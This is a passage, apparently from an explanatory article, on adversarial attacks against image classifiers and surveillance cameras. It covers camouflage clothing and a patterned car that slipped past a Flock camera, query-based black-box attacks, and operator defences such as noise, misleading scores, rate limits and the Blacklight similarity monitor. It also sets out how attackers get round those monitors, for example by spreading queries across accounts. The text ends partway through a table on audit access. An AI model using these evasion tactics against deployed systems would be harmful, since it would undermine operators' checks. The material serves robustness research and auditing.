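Neither figure is a physical success rate. Price's preview promised that Swearingen would end the talk by making ten models fail live on stage with a printed pattern. A stage demonstration can prove that a printed pattern sometimes works, but estimating how often it works on the street would require counting successes and failures across many people, distances and weather conditions.

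Each garment sold in the limited edition has its own pattern, so a good result for one sweatshirt doesn't guarantee a good result for the next. Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen also keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their models on them. That is a sensible precaution, but it also stops independent researchers from checking those patterns.

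### A theory of cameras, but not of patterns

Swearingen does have a general explanation of why such attacks are possible. In a DEF CON slide that rawveg quotes, he says that "a camera is just a parser". A parser is a program that turns raw input into a structured result, and attackers have often exploited parsers by controlling that input. Swearingen compares his attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the database runs part of it as a command.

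The comparison with SQL injection explains why the attacker's position is useful, but not why a particular pattern works. In SQL injection, an engineer can identify the characters the database misread and fix the code that let them through. A detector that misses a patterned shirt may have no single faulty line to fix. In *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, Tsui (2026) makes the related complaint that the project's literature gives little technical detail about why its patterns work.

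The project's history suggests that Swearingen relied heavily on trial and error. He tried shirts covered in text and in dozens of human faces, according to a Dark Reading report that rawveg summarises. Neither worked, and he ended up with dense geometric noise. The failed shirts were based on ideas that a person could state in a sentence, while the noise apparently wasn't. It may exploit features shared by many detectors or quirks of the models in the test set, and success rates alone don't show which.

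### The Toyota and the Flock camera

In the most direct test on a working system, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said when he presented the project at DEF CON in August.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported less impressive results in September, after Donut Media's video came out. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only if it detects a vehicle with at least 75% confidence.

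| Covering | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Detected, with confidence above 90% |
| Pattern on the body | Still detected, at times with no apparent effect |
| Pattern on the body and windows | Camera did not trigger |
| Plain wrap on the body and windows | No test reported |

The third row is real evidence because the attack got past a physical camera with its own lens, processing and threshold, which success in simulation can't guarantee. It also shows that an attacker can succeed without reducing the detector's confidence to zero. If Swearingen is right about the threshold, lowering the confidence from just over 90% to just under 75% is enough.

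The missing row limits what the test can show about the pattern. Covering the windows hides one of the most recognisable parts of a car, so a plain wrap might have worked too. Carscoops also says only that the wrap works "at times", without giving a success rate over repeated passes or a range of speeds, distances or lighting.

The second row may be the more useful result for judging simulations. The searcher had the detector's model file, but the wrap still failed on the car's bodywork. Carscoops attributes the failure to the camera also using other information, such as the wheels and the car's heat. If so, the detector in the file was only part of the system. Heat alone can't have been enough to trigger the camera, because covering the windows didn't remove the heat.

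The car test is even weaker evidence about the clothes. A car is rigid and its wrap stays flat, while a shirt folds and moves, and the detector's target was a vehicle rather than a person. The simulated 61.7% for garments and the one successful configuration of the Yaris therefore don't confirm each other.

The result has little practical value for an ordinary driver. Wrapping a car is expensive, covering the windows blocks the driver's view, and people would easily recognise the car afterwards.

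### Clothes that can't be updated

The day before Swearingen unveiled the clothing at DEF CON, the security writer Bruce Schneier criticised such products in general, without naming noRecognition. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he worried that they are mostly "security theater", which makes people feel safer without making them safer. He argued that nobody should trust such clothing without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may stop working when the software changes.

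noRecognition partly answers the first argument. Swearingen has run far more tests than most makers of such clothing are likely to have run, and the controls that hamradio.my describes are the right kind. But most of the tests were digital, and the published physical evidence consists mainly of demonstrations.

The second argument is harder to answer. A camera company can install a new model overnight, but the pattern on a shirt is fixed. The wearer wouldn't know if the pattern had stopped working, because passers-by can't see whether a camera has detected them. An attacker querying an online service can check whether last month's image still works. Swearingen's system can generate new patterns every minute, which would help him respond to an update but wouldn't help someone who has already bought the hoodie.

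### What attackers do instead

People with something to gain from fooling a model often use simpler methods than researchers do. In the 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues contrast the sophisticated algorithms in academic research with the simple tactics that security teams encounter. They argue that this gap is why companies haven't made defences against adversarial inputs a priority.

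One case study concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector looked for such pages by their appearance, and attackers tried to evade it with simple tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo. An attacker can think of these tricks without gradients or millions of queries, by guessing that the detector looks for logos. Like evolutionary search, this is trial and error, but it starts with an idea about what the model relies on.

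The same reasoning applies to cameras. Someone who wants to avoid face recognition can put on a mask, which takes no computation and doesn't depend on which model the camera runs. Attackers have reason to use an evolved pattern mainly when an obvious disguise would cause trouble or when they want to leave the face uncovered.

This evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it would miss a faint perturbation that got past both the detector and the people checking its results. The case studies also come from online services, so we can't use them to estimate how often people try to fool cameras.

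Such a search may also have become easier to run since 2022. Swearingen built his system at home and used AI throughout, including to build and train the model that generates the patterns. His project is evidence that one skilled person can run such a search, but he is a security researcher who publicised his attack, so it doesn't show that criminals already do.

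## What operators can do by limiting and watching queries

Unlike an attacker with a private copy of the model, an attacker who searches through a service leaves the operator a long record of queries, many of them nearly identical. The operator can make each answer less useful, make queries slower or more expensive, or check the record for signs of a search. These measures can make the model's errors much harder to find, but they don't correct them.

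### Hiding and rounding scores

If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, the attacker can't tell that a change lowered "cat" from 0.812 to 0.808, because both appear as 0.81. Rounding hinders targeted attacks more. If the target class starts at 0.0004, it appears as 0.00, and every candidate that leaves it below 0.005 gets the same score, so the search can't rank them.

Returning only the label goes further, but the effect depends on the attack. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet network with up to 100,000 queries each. NES succeeded on 99% of images with scores and on 20% with labels alone. HopSkipJump, which also used only labels, succeeded on 99%, with an average of 12,402 queries, compared with 11,201 for NES with scores. HopSkipJump was allowed larger perturbations, so the comparison favors it, but hiding scores clearly doesn't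 stop a determined attacker. It also deprives honest customers of scores they may use to decide which answers a person should check.

### Noisy answers

An operator can also add a little random noise to each image before classifying it. If the four-pixel classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every pixel, the lead varies by about 0.077 from one query to the next. An attacker who moves pixel 1 by 0.01 changes the lead by only 0.03, which the noise hides, but moving it by 0.1 changes the lead by 0.3, which is easy to see.

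Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, also found, more generally, that protection depends on how large the operator's noise is compared with the attacker's changes. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reported that even slight noise defeats most of them while barely affecting accuracy.

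The attacker can respond by submitting the same image repeatedly and averaging the answers, as Alzantot and colleagues did with GenAttack. In the four-pixel example, 60 copies bring the noise in the lead down to 0.01. Noise therefore multiplies the number of queries a search needs but doesn't stop it. Adding more noise increases that number further, but also makes the model mislabel more ordinary images near the decision boundary. An ordinary image with a lead of 0.05 would get the wrong label about a quarter of the time. Qin and colleagues reduce this problem by training the model further on noisy images.

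### Misleading scores

Averaging repeated answers doesn't help an attacker if the answers are consistently wrong. Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, alter the returned scores so that, over short distances, they tend to rise when the true scores fall. An attacker who keeps each change that appears to lower the correct class's lead then keeps the wrong changes. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a network with this defence still classified 80.59% of images correctly after Square Attack had used 2,500 queries per image. With adversarial training, the best earlier defence in the comparison, the figure was 67.44%.

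Adversarial training makes the network harder to fool, while altered scores only mislead attackers who rely on them. Altering the scores is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the network's errors in place. It does not affect an attacker who uses only the label.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic way to choose the misleading scores. For each query, the method computes the true gradient of the lead and looks for scores whose apparent gradient points as far away from it as possible. The top label must stay the same, and the total change to the scores must stay within a fixed limit. The method uses no randomness, so repeating a query returns the same misleading answer. In tests against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet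 networks, the paper reports better protection than earlier defences, with no loss of accuracy. Another method, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), is aimed at score-based attackers who adapt to a defence.

### Rate limits and charges

A rate limit slows every search, but it must be high enough for large customers. In 2019, Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute. The median NES attack with full scores needs 11,550 queries, which would take about six and a half minutes at that rate. The label-only version needs 2.7 million, which would still take only 25 hours.

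A cap of 1,000 queries a day would lengthen these times to 12 days and more than seven years. It would also make a shop with 100,000 product photographs wait more than three months for its labels. An attacker with ten accounts could work ten times as fast, unless the operator can tell that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

Charging for queries has much the same weakness, because someone who badly wants one adversarial input can afford the prices that honest customers will pay for thousands of images.

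### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Stateful detection targets the one thing that distinguishes a search from ordinary heavy use, which is that the queries resemble each other. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built such a monitor for CIFAR-10 images. It keeps a history for each account and handles a new query as follows:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the image into 256 numbers. Training teaches it to give similar numbers to versions of the same picture that differ in brightness, position or rotation.
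2. The monitor finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor reports an attack. The operator closes the account and clears its history.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. They measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would lose before finding one adversarial input. An attacker using the boundary attack needed 14,720 queries on average and lost 288 accounts. With the label-only version of NES, the attacker needed 325,200 queries and lost 6,377 accounts.

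Both come to one account for every 51 queries. This monitor can't react any faster, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The number of accounts an attack needs therefore depends on how many queries it makes, and newer attacks make fewer. HopSkipJump averaged 1,205 queries on CIFAR-10 in Li and colleagues' tests, which would require about 24 accounts at the same rate.

Twenty-four accounts may be a lot for an attacker if each one requires a new credit card. Li and colleagues assume that accounts are easy to get and that the attacker continues from the next one. In their example, the monitor caught 6 of an attacker's 328 queries, and the model answered the other 322.

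### Blacklight

The remedy is to compare each query with every user's earlier queries. Blacklight, a monitor by Li and colleagues, does this in a few milliseconds by giving each image a short fingerprint. Using the encoder instead is too slow; they measured 12 seconds per query with a million stored images.

To make the fingerprint, Blacklight shifts the pixel values by secret random amounts and rounds them coarsely, in steps of 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, so most tiny changes disappear. It then puts the values in one row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet). A hash function turns each run into a random-looking number, and identical runs always get the same number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 runs, and Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier one, from any account, the operator refuses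 to answer the query.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it replaces fewer than one of the 50 hashes. Two unrelated photographs have almost no hashes in common.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image tasks. Blacklight detected every attack before the attack succeeded, usually within 2 to 8 queries, though the slower boundary attack took 18 to 42. It caught 64% to 95% of the boundary attack's queries and more than 96% of the queries from every other attack. When the operator refused the detected queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 tries.

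Blacklight has to clear its records periodically, and a patient attacker could wait for that. In the first version of the work, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) estimated that with daily clearing the fastest attack would take about three years. Extra accounts wouldn't shorten the wait, because all accounts share the same records.

### Honest users who look like attackers

A monitor that refuses similar images will also refuse some honest ones. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens with several kinds of harmless pictures:

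| Harmless images | Share that Blacklight flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard test images | Under 0.1% |
| Flickr photographs found with the same keyword | 0.37% |
| Frames from YouTube videos of faces | 1.74% |

They removed exact copies first, which seems fair because an exact copy gives an attacker no new information and the operator can return the stored answer. An ordinary image-matching hash did far worse on the same material, flagging over 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

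Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day, according to Li and colleagues. With a false-positive rate of 0.37%, Blacklight would refuse about 1.1 million harmless images daily at that volume, and most of its alarms would be false unless attackers were sending queries on a similar scale. Li and colleagues prefer refusing individual answers to closing accounts because a mistaken refusal does less harm.

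Later work, including *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), found that attackers can get past such monitors by adapting to them. A stricter similarity rule would catch more of those attackers but would also flag more security cameras, which send nearly the same picture all day.

Lee and colleagues add a second check to separate the two. Once the monitor has collected at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether each score depends on the ones before it. Scores in a search should show this dependence, because the attacker builds each query on earlier answers and the score drifts towards an error. Scores for a quiet street shouldn't drift this way.

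They mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and camera stills. On ImageNet, their monitor caught nearly all of the attack queries, and 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless. Blacklight, with its usual settings, caught 91% of the attack queries, and 42% of the queries it flagged were harmless. The 42% is consistent with Blacklight's much lower false-alarm rates because it is a share of the flagged queries, not of all harmless queries, and because the test deliberately included many camera stills.

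The stills in that test arrived in random order, which removes any natural drift. In a smaller test with successive stills, the new monitor raised no false alarms. But a person walking steadily towards a camera could produce a drifting score, so the method needs testing on more kinds of video.

### When a failed attempt costs more than a successful one

Most research on query-only attacks counts every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misstates the difficulty of attacking a content filter, such as one that blocks nude pictures on a social network. A query that passes the filter is just another upload. A query that the filter flags counts as a violation and may get the account suspended. They propose measuring

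cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

A query is flagged if the filter recognises the forbidden content, whether or not anyone is monitoring for similar queries. Label-only attacks are flagged often because they test both sides of the decision boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues tested five standard attacks on ImageNet, treating the original class as the forbidden one, and found that between 50% and 84% of the queries would have been flagged.

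They then attacked a commercial detector of nude images with a standard method, RayS, and with a version they redesigned to get flagged less often. The table shows how many queries each version needed to reach a median perturbation of 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The last column assumes that the attacker loses an account after seven violations, based on Meta's rules in 2023.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts used |
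|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | About 25 |
| Redesigned RayS | 311 | 79 | About 12 |

RayS is the better attack by the usual count, but it needs about twice as many accounts. The account figures are hypothetical, since the tested detector charged the same for every query and penalized no one.

For attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the versions redesigned to avoid flags were flagged less often but needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. An operator who combines penalties for flagged content with a rate limit therefore puts the attacker in a difficult position, because reducing flags increases total queries and vice versa.

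*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) also notes that even a few hundred flagged queries would be enough to alert a defender. However, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports attacks that balance the two kinds of query and improve on earlier ones by up to 40% in some settings.

The argument applies only where a failed attempt has consequences. A service that labels holiday photographs, for example, has no reason to penalise someone for uploading a picture that it labels correctly.

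### Searches the operator never sees

Monitoring can't detect a search that the attacker runs somewhere else. Someone who has extracted the model from a camera can run millions of queries at home, and an attacker who relies on transfer may submit only the finished image.

Chen and colleagues suggest combining their monitor with a defence against transfer attacks, which trains the network on adversarial inputs made for other networks. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the success rate of one simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. But it also raised the network's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%, so customers would get nearly twice as many errors even when nobody is attacking.

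An attacker who doesn't care which image the model gets wrong doesn't need a search. With a classifier that is 92% accurate, trying about 13 different ordinary photographs should be enough to find an error, and a similarity monitor shouldn't flag them because they don't resemble each other.

These defences can also obstruct audits. An auditor running an evolutionary search sends similar images whose scores drift towards an error, which is the pattern Lee and colleagues' monitor is designed to detect. The queries alone don't distinguish an auditor from an attacker, so the operator has to exempt the auditor's account or provide a separate copy of the system. Otherwise, refused queries and altered scores may make the search fail even when the model is easy to fool.

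## What query-only search can show in an audit

Suppose an auditor runs an evolutionary search on 1,000 photographs with a fixed perturbation limit. The classifier mislabels 60 of them before the auditor changes anything, and the search finds adversarial versions of another 340 but finds none for the remaining 600. The auditor reports a robust accuracy of 60%.

The 340 adversarial inputs prove that the classifier fails on them. Anyone with access to the same model can resubmit them, measure the perturbations and see the wrong labels, without knowing how the auditor found them. The 600 failed searches are much weaker evidence of robustness, because the search may have missed adversarial inputs. The true robust accuracy on these photographs is therefore at most 60% and could be far lower.

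Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. An attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Upper and lower bounds

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the limit changes the label. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a small CIFAR-10 network for which the two bounds are nearly equal. With changes of up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, a difference of 40 images out of 10,000. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, which is too inaccurate for most purposes.

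Most networks have no useful lower bound on robust accuracy, and their upper bound falls whenever somebody finds a better attack. One CIFAR-10 defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A standard set of four attacks later reduced the same network's figure to 18.50%, and RobustBench now lists 7.40%, mainly because somebody ran one of those attacks, Square Attack, from 30 random starts.

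*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests several checks that can help an auditor with query-only access tell a strong model from a weak search. The auditor can raise the perturbation limit until the search ought to succeed every time. If each pixel value may change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, any photograph can become a plain grey rectangle, so if the classifier still seems accurate at that limit, the search is broken. The auditor can also run the same search on an undefended model, and double the query budget to see whether more attacks succeed. A search that fails any of these checks isn't good enough, though one that passes them all may still be too weak.

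Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image. If one search fails on 60% of the photographs and another fails on 65%, both may fail on as few as 25%, because they can succeed on different photographs. The two averages alone would not show this.

Even a perfect search gives results only for the photographs tested. With 1,000 photographs chosen at random, the result for the whole collection could differ from the test result by about three percentage points.

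### When gradients mislead the auditor

An auditor with white-box access can also get a falsely reassuring result. Suppose the four-pixel classifier rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before computing the lead. A tiny change to a pixel then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. This is gradient masking, which misleading scores also cause. But lowering pixel 1 by 0.1 and raising pixel 2 by 0.1 still causes an error, and a search that makes changes of that size finds it as easily as before.

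Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps like rounding that have no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some passed the image through so many layers of computation that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

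"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports attacks that defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. For a step like rounding, the attack ran the network normally but computed the gradient as if the step were absent. In the four-pixel example, this immediately recovers the weights 3, −2, 1 and −1. For random defences, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws.

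Rounding can also cause masking unintentionally. If a network's scores are very large, the softmax gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual training loss becomes zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing all its scores by a constant changed none of the predicted labels but made the standard gradient attack work much better.

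Query-only search is useful in an audit because it doesn't depend on the gradient. Someone with white-box access can do everything a query-only attacker can, so the best gradient attack should do at least as well on nearly every image. If query-only search succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, Carlini and colleagues advise examining those images to find out what went wrong.

Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

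- A one-step gradient attack does better than one with many steps.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that a gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't increase the success rate.
- An attack with no limit still fails on some images.

Researchers soon began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case of masking, so a defence can pass all five tests and still appear robust because its gradients are masked.

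### Four attacks at once

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without tuning the attacks by hand. It combines four attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds:

- a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size and uses the usual training loss
- the same attack with a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant
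- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, the random search with squares, with 5,000 queries per image

Square Attack is in the set because it fails for different reasons from the other three attacks. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences after each attack, with changes of about 8 steps per pixel value.

| Defence | No attack | Gradient, usual loss | Gradient, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
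|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

The adversarially trained network shows the healthy pattern, in which the gradient attacks agree and Square Attack does somewhat worse. On the network based on neural level sets, the one with the very large scores, an auditor who ran only the usual gradient attack would have reported 79.67%, but Square Attack's 47.99% would have revealed the problem. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack beat every gradient attack, and FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly.

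The last row shows that a query-only audit can overestimate a model's robustness. Accuracy under Square Attack was 71.43%, although nearly every image had an adversarial version within the limit. Against one randomised defence, accuracy was 78.61% under Square Attack and 48.81% under a gradient attack, even though Square Attack averaged 20 answers before accepting each change.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine handwritten-digit networks and tied for strongest on the ninth. Andriushchenko and colleagues had also found that it could beat white-box attacks on defended digit classifiers.

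Researchers still use AutoAttack to check for gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) proposes a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. In its AutoAttack results, FAB and Square Attack found no errors that the two gradient attacks had missed. The paper describes this as "consistent with the absence of gradient masking", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

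### Where the records stand

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models and also records any stronger result. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, says the organisers invite attacks designed for particular defences because developers might otherwise build defences that resist only AutoAttack.

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against changes of up to 8 steps, and classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly. The adversarially trained network from 2018 in the table above had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The second-placed model scored higher on AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a gradient attack adapted to an unusual operation in its layers reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

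Nothing on the April CIFAR-10 list dates from after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or fewer people may be submitting models, but the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Training on the failures

Most of the leading models use adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights to solve

minimise the average of [ largest loss for any perturbation within the limit ]

For each training image, the program runs a short gradient attack to find a perturbation that increases the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. With a three-step attack, this takes about four gradient calculations per image instead of one. Because the short attack doesn't always find the worst perturbation, the trained network isn't guaranteed to resist every perturbation.

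Adversarial training also makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated this loss of accuracy for 186 RobustBench models by comparing them with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

| Task and limit | Models | Average accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
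| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a similar design because Bunzel couldn't find a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, based on ten models. The averages also include older and weaker models. Even so, an operator who retrains a network after an audit should expect it to make more mistakes on ordinary images, and an auditor should report both accuracies.

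### Ten thousand trials without a failure

An auditor could skip the search and test random inputs. If a system has a failure rate f, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after 10,000 trials without a failure, the auditor solves

(1 − f)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives f ≈ 0.03%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 10,000 would happen less than 5% of the time. A camera network that processes a million similar images a day could still make up to 300 mistakes daily.

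The trials put an upper limit on the failure rate, which a failed attack can't do. But that limit applies only to inputs like those in the trials, so ten thousand photographs taken on sunny days show very little about how the system performs in snow.

Random trials are also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while a deliberate attack might find it quickly.

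A low failure rate doesn't mean that errors are far away. Suppose the auditor makes 10,000 copies of one 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, and the classifier gets them all right. By the flat-boundary formula, the nearest error could still be only 0.34 away, a change that can be too faint to see. If the boundary isn't flat, an error could be even closer.

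### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses the same noisy copies to prove a stronger result about a different classifier, called the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the original classifier on every copy, and returns the most common label.

Say that a share p of the noisy copies get the label "cat", where p is more than half. An attacker who moves the photograph by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies. For a given p, the share labelled "cat" falls fastest if the boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. In that worst case, the share after the move is

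Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The share drops to one half when r reaches

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Within the radius R, "cat" is still the most common label, whatever shape the boundary has. If all 10,000 copies are labelled "cat", the auditor can be 95% confident that p is at least 99.97%. For σ = 0.1, this gives a radius of 0.34, within which the smoothed classifier can't change its answer as long as the estimate of p is right. The random test gave the same number, but as the distance at which the original classifier might already fail.

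*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that the guarantee for this kind of noise is tight. Its ImageNet classifier gave correct and certified answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certification method was feasible on ImageNet.

Ten times as many copies, all with the same label, would raise the radius in the example only from 0.34 to 0.40. Stronger noise helps more, but it also makes images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires the classifier to label 84% of very noisy copies correctly. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the guarantee is probabilistic, because p is estimated from a sample. The guarantee also covers only one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own set of copies.

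The norm matters too. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the usual noise certifies only a limit on the Euclidean length of a change. Changing every value of a colour photograph by 4 steps gives a length of about 6.1, roughly 12 times Cohen and colleagues' radius, so their 49% is not comparable with RobustBench's scores for the 4-step limit.

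A query-only auditor can compute such a certificate, because the method needs only labels. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover the operator's service if that service classifies each photograph once, without noise. To use the certificate, the operator would have to deploy the smoothed version and run the network many times for each image.

### Failures outside the limit

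A perturbation limit can also exclude failures that matter. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a query-only evolutionary search to look for pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. They used four such networks, the best of which had a robust accuracy of 62.3% against changes of 4 steps.

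The search started from a picture generator instead of a photograph. CMA-ES evolved 130 numbers that controlled the generator, with 22 candidates per generation and at most 500 generations. A candidate scored well if one network gave a high probability to one label, such as "lion", while the other network gave a high probability to a different label, such as "race car". The team then showed 1,008 of these pictures to 60 people, who chose between the two labels for each one.

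People mostly agreed with each other. A person's choice matched the majority of the other viewers about 86% of the time, and matched each of the four networks between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50% whatever people chose, because the two networks being compared always chose opposite labels, so exactly one of them matched each person's answer. People could still have sided with one network over the others, but they didn't.

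A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures were unusual by design, so these percentages can't predict error rates on street photographs. But the results show that an auditor can use evolutionary search to test more than robustness to small changes, as long as people decide what the correct answers are.

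### A failure that nobody can explain

An auditor who finds an adversarial input usually can't say what it exploits, but can still find out how serious the failure is and whether a repair works.

When the search finds a picture that the system gets wrong, the auditor should first reproduce the wrong answer by saving the picture as an ordinary file, which rounds the pixel values, and submitting it to the complete system again. If the operator adds random noise, one wrong answer may be luck, so the auditor needs to submit the picture perhaps 100 times and report how often the system gets it wrong.

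An auditor can then test the perturbation on new photographs to see how far the failure spreads. Suppose it changes the label on 90 of 300. An equally strong random pattern, which serves as a control like the plain garment in the clothing tests, might change 75. Chance could easily produce that difference of 5 percentage points, so the auditor would have found little more than a general weakness to busy patterns. If the random pattern changes only 6 labels, the search has found a more specific weakness. Repeating the test in different light, at different distances and with different cameras shows where the operator should have a person check the results.

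To block the pattern in the four-pixel example, the operator could add a filter that rejects any image in which pixel 1 has gone down and pixel 2 has gone up. The attacker could still cause an error by lowering pixels 1 and 3 and raising pixel 4, because the filter doesn't move the decision boundary.

Retraining on many perturbed images can move the boundary, but the auditor has to search again to find out whether it has. The new search should start from scratch, because the network has just learned to handle the old adversarial inputs. It should also include methods the developers didn't use in training, because, as Carlini and colleagues warn, a network can learn to resist one attack and remain open to others.

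If the new search needs 100 times as many queries, the errors may have moved about ten times further away, or the scores may have become less useful to the search. A label-only attack helps distinguish these explanations, as does submitting adversarial inputs made for a similar undefended network, since making them doesn't require the retrained network's scores or gradients. On RobustBench, one network's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% after someone attacked the model it was based on and tested the resulting inputs on the network.

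A search that returns only its single best candidate may keep finding the same weakness. The 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues describes quality-diversity methods, which keep the best candidate in each of many categories. An auditor testing a person detector could keep the best candidate for each combination of distance, lighting and clothing. This gives the developers a varied set of failures to train on and shows them the combinations where the search found no failures.

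### How much access is enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input |
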